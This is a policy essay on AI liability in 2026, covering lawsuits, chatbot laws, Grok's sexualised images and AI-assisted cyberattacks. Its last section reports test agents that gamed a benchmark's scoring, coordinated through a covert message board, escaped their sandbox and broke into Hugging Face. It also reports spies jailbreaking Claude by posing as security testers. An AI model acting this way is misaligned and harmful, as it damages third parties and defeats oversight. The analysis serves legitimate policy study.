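On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their own state courts. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, found that the states share lawyers and large identical passages. Florida had sued in June. (California's suit in November concerns hacking by OpenAI's agents.)

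The states' main charge is that OpenAI told parents and the public that its products were safe when they were not. Consumer protection laws generally let a state seek penalties for misleading claims without proving that the product caused a particular death, which is the difficult step for the Raines. A user's long history of illness or a criminal's free choice is therefore much less of a defence. The states also accuse OpenAI of collecting children's data without proper consent.

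Their complaints cover every stage of OpenAI's business. The allegations about safety claims and data concern how OpenAI sells and runs ChatGPT, while those about flattery and imitated emotion concern both the product and the model's training. Iowa goes furthest towards regulating development, with a separate count over how OpenAI tests autonomous agents. None of the main charges puts responsibility on users, although many of the examples involve people who asked for something dangerous.

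### Laws on companion chatbots

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, applies to companies that offer companion chatbots, meaning systems that can meet a person's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. The company must make clear that the chatbot is not human if a reasonable person might be misled. It must also have a published procedure for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, including referrals to crisis services. Every three hours, it must remind users it knows to be minors to take a break, and it must take reasonable steps to keep sexually explicit images from them. People harmed can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

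These are deployment rules, and the law does not tell anyone how to train a model. Other measures chose different targets.

| Measure | Main requirement | Target |
|---|---|---|
| New York's companion law, in force since November 2025 | Procedures for detecting suicidal thoughts, and regular reminders that the chatbot is not human | Deployment |
| California's SB 243 | As above, with extra protection for minors | Deployment |
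| California's AB 1064, vetoed in October 2025 | No companion chatbots for children if they could foreseeably encourage self-harm or certain other harms | Deployment, with strong pressure on training |
| GUARD Act, a federal bill introduced in October 2025 | Age checks and a ban on AI companions for minors | User access |

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 243 and vetoed AB 1064 on the same day, saying AB 1064 might end up banning minors from chatbots altogether. His worry was reasonable. No developer can promise that a model will never produce a harmful answer, so the safest way to comply would have been to bar minors.

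SB 243 only partly fits the Raines' account. State senator Steve Padilla introduced it in January 2025, after Setzer's death and before Raine's, so it was already pending when the Raines sued. An earlier version would have restricted reward techniques that keep people coming back, which is close to the family's main complaint, but legislators removed that provision. They kept the requirement to refer users to crisis services, which OpenAI says it did for Raine more than 100 times. The duty to prevent harmful content is more relevant to his case, though the law largely lets the company decide how to do this.

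The focus on children reflects the best-known cases more than the litigation as a whole. Of the first eight suits that lawyers asked the California courts to coordinate, only two involved minors, Adam Raine and 17-year-old Amaurie Lacey. The other six involved adults, whom age limits would not have protected.

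## Grok's sexualised images and the blame placed on users

The conversations in the OpenAI lawsuits were private, and the two sides still dispute what they show. Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, posted its pictures publicly on X, the social network that xAI also owned, where anyone could see the request and the result underneath. There was fairly little to dispute about what had happened, so people argued mostly about who was to blame.

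### How many images there were

On X, a user could reply to a stranger's photo with a request such as "put her in a bikini", and Grok's account would post the altered picture. Scattered cases came to light in May 2025, and the practice took off after xAI launched an editing feature on 29 December. Briefly's *Grok AI generated about 3m sexualised images this month, research says* cites a count by the firm Peryton Intelligence, in which requests peaked at 199,612 on 2 January 2026. Most of the targets were women and girls. Musk at first joined in by reposting pictures of himself and Bill Gates in bikinis, according to The Daily Aus' *Grok created 3 million sexualised images in eleven days*.

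The best-known estimate, from the campaign group the Center for Countering Digital Hate, is that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images on X in eleven days. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that the group sampled 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images Grok made in that period, sorted them with the help of AI, and classed 12,995 of them, or 65%, as sexualised. The group included underwear and swimwear in its definition and judged pictures by what they showed, so the total probably includes some whose subjects had agreed to them.

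The same method gave an estimate of about 23,000 sexualised images of children. At that rate the sample would have held only about 100 of them, so chance alone could move the estimate by a fifth either way, though even the low end of that range is about 18,000. Judging ages from pictures adds more error. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, writes of "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, but an estimate scaled up from a sample does not support "at least". X was also slow to remove these images. According to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, 29% of those in the sample were still up on 15 January.

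A separate study by the Paris nonprofit AI Forensics looked at 50,000 posts mentioning Grok from the last week of December. It found people in "minimal attire" in 53% of the images, Computer Weekly reports. The two studies used different samples and definitions, but both suggest that undressing people was a main use of the tool that week.

### What Musk and xAI said and changed

In early January, X's Safety account announced that "anyone using or prompting Grok to make illegal content" would face the same consequences as someone who uploads it. Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) reports that X gave the BBC the same statement when Britain opened an investigation. The statement treated Grok as a mechanical cause, in Stone's terms. Musk wrote on 14 January that Grok made images only when users asked for them, and that he was "not aware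 of any naked underage images generated by Grok". A week earlier, AI Forensics had reported that almost 10% of 800 items recovered from Grok's separate website and app appeared to show very young people in sexual activity. PoliticsHome's *Ofcom Launches Formal Investigation Into X Over Alleged Grok Sexualised Imagery* (2026) reports that Musk also accused the UK of wanting to suppress free speech.

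While blaming users, the company kept changing the product. On 9 January it stopped Grok's account from making images for people who didn't pay, though everyone could still use an edit button on X and Grok's website and app. On 14 January X announced that Grok would no longer edit real people into revealing clothes. This limit applied in places where such pictures are illegal, according to IT Brief UK's *Ofcom probes X over Grok deepfake sexual imagery risk* (2026). Later that month, verified X users and people using Grok's website and app could still make such pictures. By 19 March only subscribers could use the image tool on the website and app.

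Charging for the tool restricts who can use it and makes users easier to trace, but it doesn't make the model more likely to refuse their requests. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that sexualised images were still on Grok's platform. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) cites a Reuters finding, which it doesn't date, that Grok still made sexualised images even when users said the subject had not consented.

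### Whom the authorities pursued

| Authority or law | Target | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator | The platform's handling of illegal content | Open since 12 January, no provisional finding |
| European Commission | The platform's assessment of the risks of adding Grok | Open since 26 January, undecided |
| California's attorney general | xAI, as maker and publisher of the images | Announced 14 January, apparently unresolved |
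| Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines | The whole service | Blocked it in January, restored access by 1 February |
| Canada's privacy commissioner | The product's image generation | Found in June that it broke privacy law |
| British criminal offence | The person prompting | In force since 6 February |
| EU ban on "nudification" tools | The product's safeguards | In force since 2 December |

Ofcom can fine X up to 10% of its worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater, and can ask a court to block the site. *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) shows that the regulator has moved slowly towards either step. In October, Ofcom dropped the part of the case about protecting children from pornography, after X fixed a flaw in its age checks that had little to do with Grok. It is still gathering evidence on whether X assessed the risk of illegal images and did enough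 to stop them spreading.

British law also limited which company Ofcom could pursue. The Online Safety Act mainly covers what users share with each other or find through a search, so it applies to a picture that Grok posts on X but generally not to one made in a private chat on Grok's own app. Ofcom (2026) said in February that it could not investigate the creation of illegal images on that app. The same day, Britain's data protection regulator opened an investigation into whether X and xAI had used personal data lawfully and built in proper safeguards. That investigation covers both Grok's development and its deployment.

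The European Commission is investigating whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of building Grok into its network, according to its *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026). X looks vulnerable on this point, because Vergnolle found that its three annual risk reports never mentioned Grok and that one of them rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". The Commission had fined X €120 million in December 2025, but for other breaches, according to The Paypers' *European Commission probes X over Grok under Digital Services Act*. Vergnolle also describes intense American pressure on Europe to enforce these rules less, which may be one reason the case is taking so long.

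California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the images as material "that xAI has produced and posted online", while X said in its statement that users had made them. Nine days later, 35 state attorneys general called on xAI to stop allowing such images.

The countries that blocked Grok got the quickest response. The Philippines lifted its block after five days, once xAI had committed to removing certain tools. Malaysia lifted its block after twelve days, once X had announced new safety measures, but neither country waited long enough to see whether the changes worked.

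### New laws on image tools

The British offence applies to anyone who creates an intimate image of an adult without consent or asks for one to be created. Parliament passed it in 2025, but it was not yet in force when the scandal broke, and ministers then promised to bring it into force. It fits Kingdon's description of a solution that already exists when a problem draws attention, and it is the only measure in the table that places the blame on users, as X did. The government also promised to ban nudification tools, but Burton reports doubts in *UK steps up action on AI deepfakes as Ofcom probes X* about whether such a ban would cover a general-purpose system like Grok.

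The EU's ban covers general-purpose systems. Kitson (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, reports that providers may not market an AI system unless it has adequate technical safeguards against making such material, for example safe prompt design or abuse detection. Fines reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. Faisal (2026), in *EU Bans AI 'Nudify' Apps and Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfakes From December 2*, says the rule covers realistic depictions, without explicit consent, of an identifiable person's intimate parts or of that person in sexually explicit activity.

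An ordinary bikini picture of an adult may well fall outside that wording, even though requests for bikini pictures started the scandal. Canadian MPs dealt with this gap in April by amending a criminal bill to cover "nearly nude" images, but voted down a wider proposal on sexualised or humiliating ones.

The EU's ban has had little visible effect so far. A day after it began, nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still reachable in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). *The EU ban on sexualised AI deepfake apps takes effect* (Benton, 2026) reports that the Commission has asked Apple, Google and Meta how they keep such apps from spreading on their platforms. Small, anonymous sites are hard to fine, so regulators may end up relying on the companies that help people find them.

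### Why blaming users did not protect xAI

X's statement was partly right. Users asked for these pictures, and many must have known that the subject hadn't agreed. But X already had plenty of ill-intentioned users before 29 December. xAI changed the product that week, which explains why so many of the images appeared then and not a month earlier.

A comparison with rival chatbots supports the same conclusion, though the evidence is weaker. Vergnolle cites a legal complaint that xAI failed to implement "industry-standard guardrails", which implies that competing products would have refused. But that is a plaintiff's claim, and reporters had got Google's and OpenAI's chatbots to produce bikini pictures in December. The difference in scale is easier to establish. According to one analysis in early January, Grok produced 6,700 sexualised or nudified images an hour, 84 times as many as the five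 biggest deepfake sites combined. Vergnolle also cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025.

It also mattered who published the images. A social network normally hosts what other people upload, but xAI's software made these images and Grok's own account posted them. Whether American law shields a platform from liability for such posts is a separate dispute. Like OpenAI in the Raine case, xAI had no outside deployer to blame.

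There were also far too many users to pursue. By March, Irish police had opened 244 investigations into images made with Grok, about half of them involving suspected child sexual abuse material. That is a lot of work for a police force, but very few cases compared with the nearly 200,000 requests made worldwide in a single day.

Regulators also had something simple to ask for. xAI restricted Grok twice within a week, which showed that the earlier settings had been its own choice. The restrictions only partly fixed the problem, and it is unclear whether xAI found the rest too hard or didn't try very hard. A filter can block every request to undress a real person, but a filter that allows some of these requests has to infer consent from a photo and a sentence, which is difficult.

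Some critics treat the missing safeguards as deliberate. Vergnolle argues that xAI removed them or never built them for the sake of speed, edginess and market value, and links to a report that French prosecutors suspect Musk of encouraging the controversy to inflate X's value. Stone expects accusers to claim intent in this way. Prosecutors searched X's Paris offices in February, and Musk ignored a summons in April, but nobody has proved the suspicion in court.

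### No demand for limits on training

None of these authorities asked xAI to stop training more capable models, or proposed such a limit for anyone else. The closest things to one are the British data regulator's interest in Grok's development and an accusation, which Vergnolle mentions, that xAI trained Grok on child sexual abuse material. Both concern the data a developer uses, and a developer could address them while training ever more capable models.

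Nudification apps had been in the big app stores since 2023, long before the newest models, so a ban on training models above a set size would not have affected them. A more capable model might even do less harm if its developer trained it to recognise abusive requests. Grok stood out because it agreed to make sexualised images of people and posted them on X.

Regulators' existing powers also partly explain their choice of target. Ofcom and the Commission were applying laws written for online platforms, which gave them no obvious way to halt a training run. Ofcom couldn't pursue the standalone Grok app over the same kind of pictures, so its choice reflected its jurisdiction at least as much as its view of the cause.

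The EU's ban is better evidence that the accepted cause mattered, because legislators were writing a new rule and could have targeted something else. However, they added it to the Digital Omnibus, an unlikely place for new limits on training because the package was meant mainly to simplify and delay parts of the EU's AI law. If people simply chose their targets in advance, supporters of such limits would be expected to have used this scandal to demand them. Perhaps some did and no government listened, or perhaps they saw that bikini pictures were a poor argument for restricting frontier models.

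## Cyberattacks by people using AI, 2025–2026

Most people who asked Grok for bikini pictures did not need a very capable model, but hackers benefit much more from capability because a better model can help them break into more systems. They are also spies and thieves, whom hardly anyone defends. This strengthens both the case for blaming the user, who is clearly guilty, and the case for blaming the developer, who clearly supplied something useful.

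### Anthropic's report on a spying campaign

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed that someone was using Claude Code, its coding agent, to break into other organisations' computers. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the attacks to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a handful of them. China denied involvement.

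Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes. The spies still made the main decisions. They picked the targets and approved the move from scouting to breaking in, the use of stolen passwords and the final choice of data to take. Carro and Lagnado's participants put most of the responsibility on whoever chose the crime. By that standard this was misuse, even though the AI did most of the work.

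The spies got Claude to cooperate by claiming to work for security firms that were testing their clients' defences. Anthropic did not offer Claude in China, so the Chinese group had presumably already broken one rule on user access. Anthropic was both developer and deployer, but rather than blame its own safeguards, it described them as generally effective and said the group had manipulated the model. Over ten days it banned the accounts it found and told victims and the authorities. It then improved its detection of hacking. Anthropic also defended the continued release of models that can do this, arguing that defenders need the same abilities. That may well be true, but Anthropic has a commercial interest in the argument because it sells Claude to defenders.

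Some security specialists were unconvinced. Kevin Beaumont complained that the report left out the technical traces that would let others check for the same attackers. Dan Tentler doubted that hackers could get so much out of models that often refused or failed when he and his colleagues used them. Anthropic first said the attack made thousands of requests per second, then corrected this to thousands in total, often several per second. The report itself partly supports the sceptics, since Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, and the group relied mostly on hacking tools that anyone can download. These are good reasons to doubt how much the AI added in 2025, but they don't undermine the claim that spies used it.

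The political debate quickly shifted from the spies to AI regulation. Senator Chris Murphy called for urgent regulation, but Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told him that people who wanted to regulate open models out of existence were manipulating him. A House committee asked Anthropic's chief executive to testify. Similar misuse of AI has since become routine, and Anthropic covered more than 30 tracked groups in its September 2026 report on misuse.

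### The restriction of Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model, but did not release it to the public. *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (Willison, 2026) reports that Anthropic said the model was so good at security research that the software industry needed time to prepare. The model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave access to selected organisations, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google and Microsoft, so that they could repair their software first. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* notes that Anthropic also published a 244-page description of the model, the first time it had done this without putting the model on sale.

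Anthropic was worried about what the model could do, regardless of who used it, but it responded by limiting who could use it. It had already trained the model and did not intend to give up on others like it. WaveSpeed, which sells AI services, quotes Anthropic's eventual goal of letting users deploy models of this class safely and at scale.

Anthropic had a sound reason to restrict the model if it had really found serious flaws in every major operating system and browser, even if the company also benefited from the publicity. Online commenters wondered whether the restriction was partly marketing, and InfoQ (2026) reports that some recalled GPT-2, which OpenAI had announced but held back over safety concerns.

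On 9 June, nine weeks after the announcement, Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public, Claude Fable 5, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. By September Anthropic was offering one model in two forms, according to mythos.one's *How to Use Claude Mythos*. Anyone could use Fable 5.1, which refused or handed off high-risk requests about hacking and the life sciences, while Mythos 5.1 had looser safeguards for vetted defenders and researchers.

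Checking who customers are resembles the American rules on who may handle dangerous pathogens. It also addresses the trick the spies used in 2025, when they posed as security testers. A thief and a security tester may type the same request, so a filter that examines only the request can't reliably tell them apart, but a company that checks who its customers are has a better chance.

### The attacks of autumn 2026

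Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said on 24 November that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the attackers were using "agentic offensive frameworks", programs that let an AI model plan and carry out a break-in. These programs were designed for organisations to test their own defences. Attackers combined them with cheap open models, or with closed models they accessed through illegal resellers. Attackers reportedly used one framework, ARTEX, against the European Commission.

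The NCSC puts much of the blame on organisations with poor security. It found that the weaknesses attackers were exploiting were not new, and said that good practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) blames "tech on the cheap", and *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) quotes the agency's chief executive, Richard Horne, on vulnerabilities that organisations had "tolerated for far too long".

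A week after its November warning, the NCSC put more emphasis on what AI models can do. Its *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) warns that progress in frontier models changes the risk for every organisation. Two models had just solved the hardest hacking test built by Britain's AI Security Institute, a simulated network with no deliberately planted flaw, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). The NCSC still directed its advice at defenders, who were to expose fewer systems to the internet and repair flaws within hours. That advice had hardly changed, probably because the NCSC's job is to advise organisations on their defences and it has no power over AI developers.

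Companies in Japan reported 830 cases of unauthorised access to personal data in the first 16 days of October, compared with 303 in all of September, according to Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026). That is about five times as many per day. The figures, from Japan's Personal Information Protection Commission, don't show how many attackers used AI. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) says only that many of the breaches are thought to involve AI, and adds that one attack on a cloud provider can affect several companies. The number of attacks may therefore have risen less than the number of reports.

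On 7 October, the commission warned businesses that hold personal data. News On Japan's *Cyberattacks Hit Japanese Police and Businesses* reports concern that the hackers used Chinese-developed AI, but also quotes experts who blame slow decisions inside Japanese organisations. The government promised emergency measures.

The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), published on 5 December, blames "threat actors" who have "weaponized" the technology. (A Trump executive order requires the term "super intelligence" for AI.) Skinner (2026) points out in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* that the bureau named no culprits or victims. It advised organisations to expose fewer systems, limit what each password or key can unlock, and cut off stolen credentials automatically. It also told them to require a person's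 approval before any AI tool that reads outside e-mails or invoices can make payments or change records. That requirement would be a deployment rule if a government made it compulsory.

All three agencies accept that criminals or spies are guilty, yet they give most of their advice to the organisations under attack. These organisations are victims, but they may also have been careless with other people's data. Few people in the YouGov poll put the main blame on a company that a rogue AI had breached. Officials seem much more willing to fault such companies, perhaps because they can get them to fix problems.

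### Old methods and better tools

Considerable evidence supports the misuse account. The Hacker News' *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (2026) reports that people chose the targets and oversaw the attacks in the campaigns documented so far. Microsoft and CrowdStrike attribute two of the largest campaigns to groups in China, and Microsoft considers the group it identified state-aligned. CISA, America's cyber defence agency, says the attackers' AI frameworks have changed the speed of attacks but not the techniques.

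Japan had many more breaches in October than in April. The criminals and the unpatched software were already there in April, so they don't explain much of the increase. Better and cheaper AI tools do. Many of these attacks would probably not have happened without the improvement in the tools, which makes AI capability a but-for cause alongside the criminal's decision to attack. The law firm Mishcon de Reya warns that attackers whom a company once dismissed as low risk may now be a bigger threat than their profile suggests.

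Speed can also matter more than CISA's phrase implies. In several of the attacks Microsoft described, the group gained privileged access to an organisation's cloud systems less than three hours after first targeting it, so a security team that noticed the next morning would be too late. In the campaign CrowdStrike described, attackers targeted more than 200 organisations and planted malware at nine, a success rate of under 5%. That would be a poor result if each target took weeks of skilled work, but it may be a good one if software does most of the work on many targets at once.

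It is harder to say whose capability caused the attacks. ARTEX came out in July 2026 and was being used maliciously by August, according to the FBI, so the timing is as much evidence for the framework as a cause as for any model. A framework is of little use without a capable model, but the attackers could choose among several and could have switched if one had refused. No single developer was therefore necessarily a but-for cause, even if capable models as a group were.

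A developer sued by a victim could argue that a criminal's free choice came between its product and the harm, as OpenAI does over the Florida shooting. But the developer would have trouble calling the crime unforeseeable, because Anthropic predicted in 2025 that these techniques would spread.

### Why open models weaken user-access rules

A closed model runs on computers that its developer controls, so the developer can check who is using it, watch for hacking and close an account, as Anthropic did in 2025. Illegal resellers weaken this control by passing on access that someone else obtained, but the developer can still look for them and cut them off.

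An open model is a set of files that anyone can download and run on their own or rented hardware. Users have no account with the developer, which can't see their requests or ban them. People with modest skills can also remove many of the safeguards by training the model further. A law could require identity checks before the download, but one person who passed them could share the files with everyone else.

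Openly released software is also very hard to withdraw. GitHub, the site that hosted ARTEX, removed it on 8 October after reports of abuse. The Hacker News reports that a count found 8,427 ARTEX control panels visible on the internet between June and late November, and that 7,596 of them (90%) first appeared after the removal. Some belonged to researchers and legitimate testers. ARTEX is a framework rather than a model, but the same problem applies to any file that people have already copied.

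This leaves regulators with fewer chances to act. They can restrict hardware, for example by making cloud companies check who rents large amounts of computing power, but that would do little about small models or privately owned machines. Otherwise, their last reliable chance comes before the developer publishes the model, and a government that doubts a developer will keep a dangerous model private may want to act before training. People who blame the criminals can therefore still come to want rules for developers.

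Restricting closed models still has some value, because the best open models are some months behind. The Mythos restriction gave defenders a similar head start, which helps if they use it to repair software. A ban on open release would do more harm, because defenders, researchers and small companies use open models too. An American or British ban also would not stop developers in China, who make many of the best open models.

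### What American legislators proposed

No law or bill of 2026 appears to require identity checks for models with strong hacking ability, or to reserve such models for approved users. The access limits have come from companies. Most of the American proposals target developers instead:

- A House bill of June would make frontier developers report dangerous capabilities, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026).
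- A July bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, as Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes.
- Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports on a September draft that would also give AI companies a duty of care and override state AI laws.
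- On 1 October Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy proposed criminal and civil liability for both operators and developers of AI agents involved in hacking, according to Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*.

A fifth bill comes closest to limiting access. *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes an October proposal for federal guidance against foreign rivals who copy American models by distillation, training a new model on a stronger one's answers. The bill could slow the spread of hacking ability to foreign open models, although the sponsor Johnson quotes was mainly concerned about rivals taking what American companies had spent heavily to develop.

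Officials consistently blame the people who misuse AI models, yet no serious bill addresses who may use them. This suggests that the accepted cause of an attack doesn't decide the rule, although legislators may have seen that the law can't reach foreign spies and that identity checks don't work on open models. The shutdown bill also responded to a different kind of event, the July attack by OpenAI's own agents, which had no malicious user. Murphy had called for AI regulation after the Chinese spying campaign, a clear case of misuse, which gives some support to the view that legislators choose whom to regulate before they settle on a cause. But his 2025 demand was too general to show that he already had developer liability in mind.

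## OpenAI's agents and the attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. No person chose this target, unlike those in the hacking campaigns of autumn 2026.

### The test and the break-in

The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company ran it without its usual safeguards against hacking to measure the most its models could do. Two models took part in the break-in. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sold to customers. The other, which did most of the damage, was a research prototype that OpenAI says it never meant to release. The company had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents. In the test, though, each agent was supposed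 to work alone in a sandbox, a sealed computing environment with no direct access to the internet.

The trouble began two months earlier, in training runs on unrelated tasks. One agent needed a file it couldn't reach, so it left a note on a server that many agents used to get software, asking for the file. Other agents found notes like this and added their own, and the server became a message board.

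| 2026 | What the agents did | What people at OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 12–26 May | Exchanged notes and reached the internet | One team noticed notes and forbidden internet access |
| 26–27 June | Took administrator control of the server | Traced an alert to ExploitGym and decided the test could continue |
| 4–7 July | Overloaded the server until it failed | Took it offline, blocked the known flaws and resumed testing |
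| 8–13 July | Found a new way to exchange notes, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face | No recorded response |
| 16–17 July | | Read Hugging Face's announcement of an attack and asked whether OpenAI's own data was safe |
| 19–20 July | Took control of some of OpenAI's research systems | Followed up an alert and connected the agents with Hugging Face |

The agents escaped in July through a previously unknown flaw in another company's software that OpenAI ran on its own servers. Hugging Face later recovered a log of about 17,600 actions from 9 to 13 July. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach, 2026) lists what the agents reached, including five customer datasets that seemed related to the test, internal credentials, a database and some source code. Hugging Face found no unauthorised changes to any software it shipped. The attack lasted about two and a half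 days, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* of 16 November.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent six days at OpenAI examining what the agents had done. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and about 700 joined the attack, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. OpenAI had first said that the models were looking for the test's solutions in Hugging Face's database, but according to METR, they apparently attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's scoring program worked. Greenblatt (2026) writes in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents had a way to cheat on the whole test within four hours, then worked for days on getting the scoring program to accept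 it.

On either account, the agents were trying to get a high score, not money or freedom. The evidence calls for some caution because 7% of the transcripts METR examined were spoofed, and six days is a short time to examine 70,000 messages.

OpenAI and California disagree about how the company found out. OpenAI (2026) first said, on 21 July, that its security team had discovered the activity internally. California says OpenAI learned of it from Hugging Face. The later technical report supports part of each account. An alert on 19 July led OpenAI's staff to Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, but they needed Hugging Face's help to confirm that both companies were investigating the same incident. By then Hugging Face had stopped the attack and announced it. OpenAI had also missed much better chances in May and June. It says the leaders responsible for incident response did not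 know about the message board in early July, although some of their colleagues did.

### When the culprit was still unknown

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, was the first public account of the attack and presented it as misuse. It described an intrusion that AI agents had carried out from start to finish. The company did not know whose agents they were. It supposed that the attacker had either bypassed the safeguards on a commercial model or used an open one, and it reported the crime to the authorities.

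Hugging Face also complained about the safeguards on commercial models, which had blocked its staff's requests to analyse the attack logs because the logs were full of real attack commands. The staff used an open model instead. The company advised other defenders to have a capable model ready on their own computers before an attack.

Five days later OpenAI came forward. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said he strongly believed there was "no malicious intent", according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. He also argued that AI safety depends on giving every defender broad access to AI. This advice had hardly changed even though the culprit had. Hugging Face's business depends on openly shared models, so it may have chosen the remedy before considering the cause, although defenders do need good models whoever is attacking.

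### A developer with nobody else to blame

OpenAI trained the models, built the test and gave the instructions, so it was developer, deployer and user at once. Identity checks on users would have covered only OpenAI's own researchers. Deployment rules normally apply once a company puts a model into a product. Even a duty to test models before release would not have covered a prototype that OpenAI never planned to release. To prevent this attack, a rule would have had to govern how developers train and test models, including models they don't release.

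A supplier's software and Hugging Face's systems had flaws, and some Hugging Face users had left credentials where anyone could find them. Had any one of these failures been absent, the attack would not have happened. But none of the people responsible for them had decided to run a hacking test with the safeguards off, and few critics seem to have blamed them. The YouGov poll of Britons gave a similar result.

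The agents acted only partly against instructions. OpenAI had told them to hack, though only the targets it had set up for them. It had also trained the prototype during the weeks when the message board was open, so the model may have learned to use such boards because of a fault in OpenAI's own training environment. OpenAI says its product monitoring would have flagged the attack as unsafe. That is some comfort to its customers, but it makes the lack of such monitoring in the test harder to excuse.

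### Rogue machines, a careless company or a careless industry

| Account of the cause | What it asks regulators to do |
|---|---|
| The AI went rogue, because such models are too capable to control | Halt or limit the training of more capable models |
| OpenAI was careless with models it knew to be dangerous | Penalise OpenAI and make it test models safely |
| The whole industry's testing has fallen behind its models | Set common standards and require every developer to report incidents |

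The rogue-AI account caught the public's imagination. A reporter for Fortune (2026) compared Hugging Face's 23-page report on the attack to a science-fiction novel, and readers commenting on its first disclosure debated whether this was the plot of the second or the third *Terminator* film. The account is politically useful both to companies, which can use it to suggest that events were beyond anyone's control, and to people who want to stop AI development, who can argue from it that nobody will ever control such models.

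California rejects it. The state says press reports and OpenAI's "self-serving statements" evoke "science fiction fantasies". It says the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test dangerous models in a weak environment without proper oversight.

California also says that these models do not behave predictably, but harm can be "foreseeable" even when its timing is not. A zoo has to build a fence that will hold a tiger, even though it can't predict when the tiger will try to escape. OpenAI's best defence is that it had blocked the flaws it knew about in early July and that the agents then found a new one. This is less persuasive because the test, ExploitGym, measures how well models find security flaws, and a sandbox that fails when they find one is unsuitable for that test.

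OpenAI has said publicly that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" for a problem that every major lab faces. This is a fair reason to want rules for all developers but a weak defence for any one of them. In 1932 an American appeals court held a tugboat company responsible for barges lost in a storm because its tugs lacked working radios, which would have picked up a weather warning. Few tugs carried radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand wrote that a whole industry can be slow to take an obvious precaution.

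### California's complaint

Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, is suing OpenAI for public nuisance, which covers conduct that endangers a whole community. He also claims that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law by assuring the public that it tested its models under strict control and constant oversight. Stanciuc (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*, reports that the state wants an injunction, an order to end the danger, repayment of improper gains and fines of $2,500 per violation.

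The fines depend heavily on how the court counts violations. OpenAI has told Bonta's office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If each incident counted as one violation, the maximum would be a little over $200,000, a negligible amount for OpenAI. But California courts have sometimes counted a violation for each person who received a misleading statement, and a million such people would bring the maximum to $2.5 billion.

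The state's list of incidents includes cases at RubyGems, a library of shared code, and at the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia. OpenAI has warned dozens of organisations that its agents entered their systems, and some agents reached employees' names, birth dates and addresses. By mid-October the company had published only 19 cases, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026), though the two counts may use different definitions. A figure of 80 is hard to judge without knowing how many tests OpenAI ran and how serious each incident was. California says it sought details by subpoena and got mostly public information, blog posts and redacted documents.

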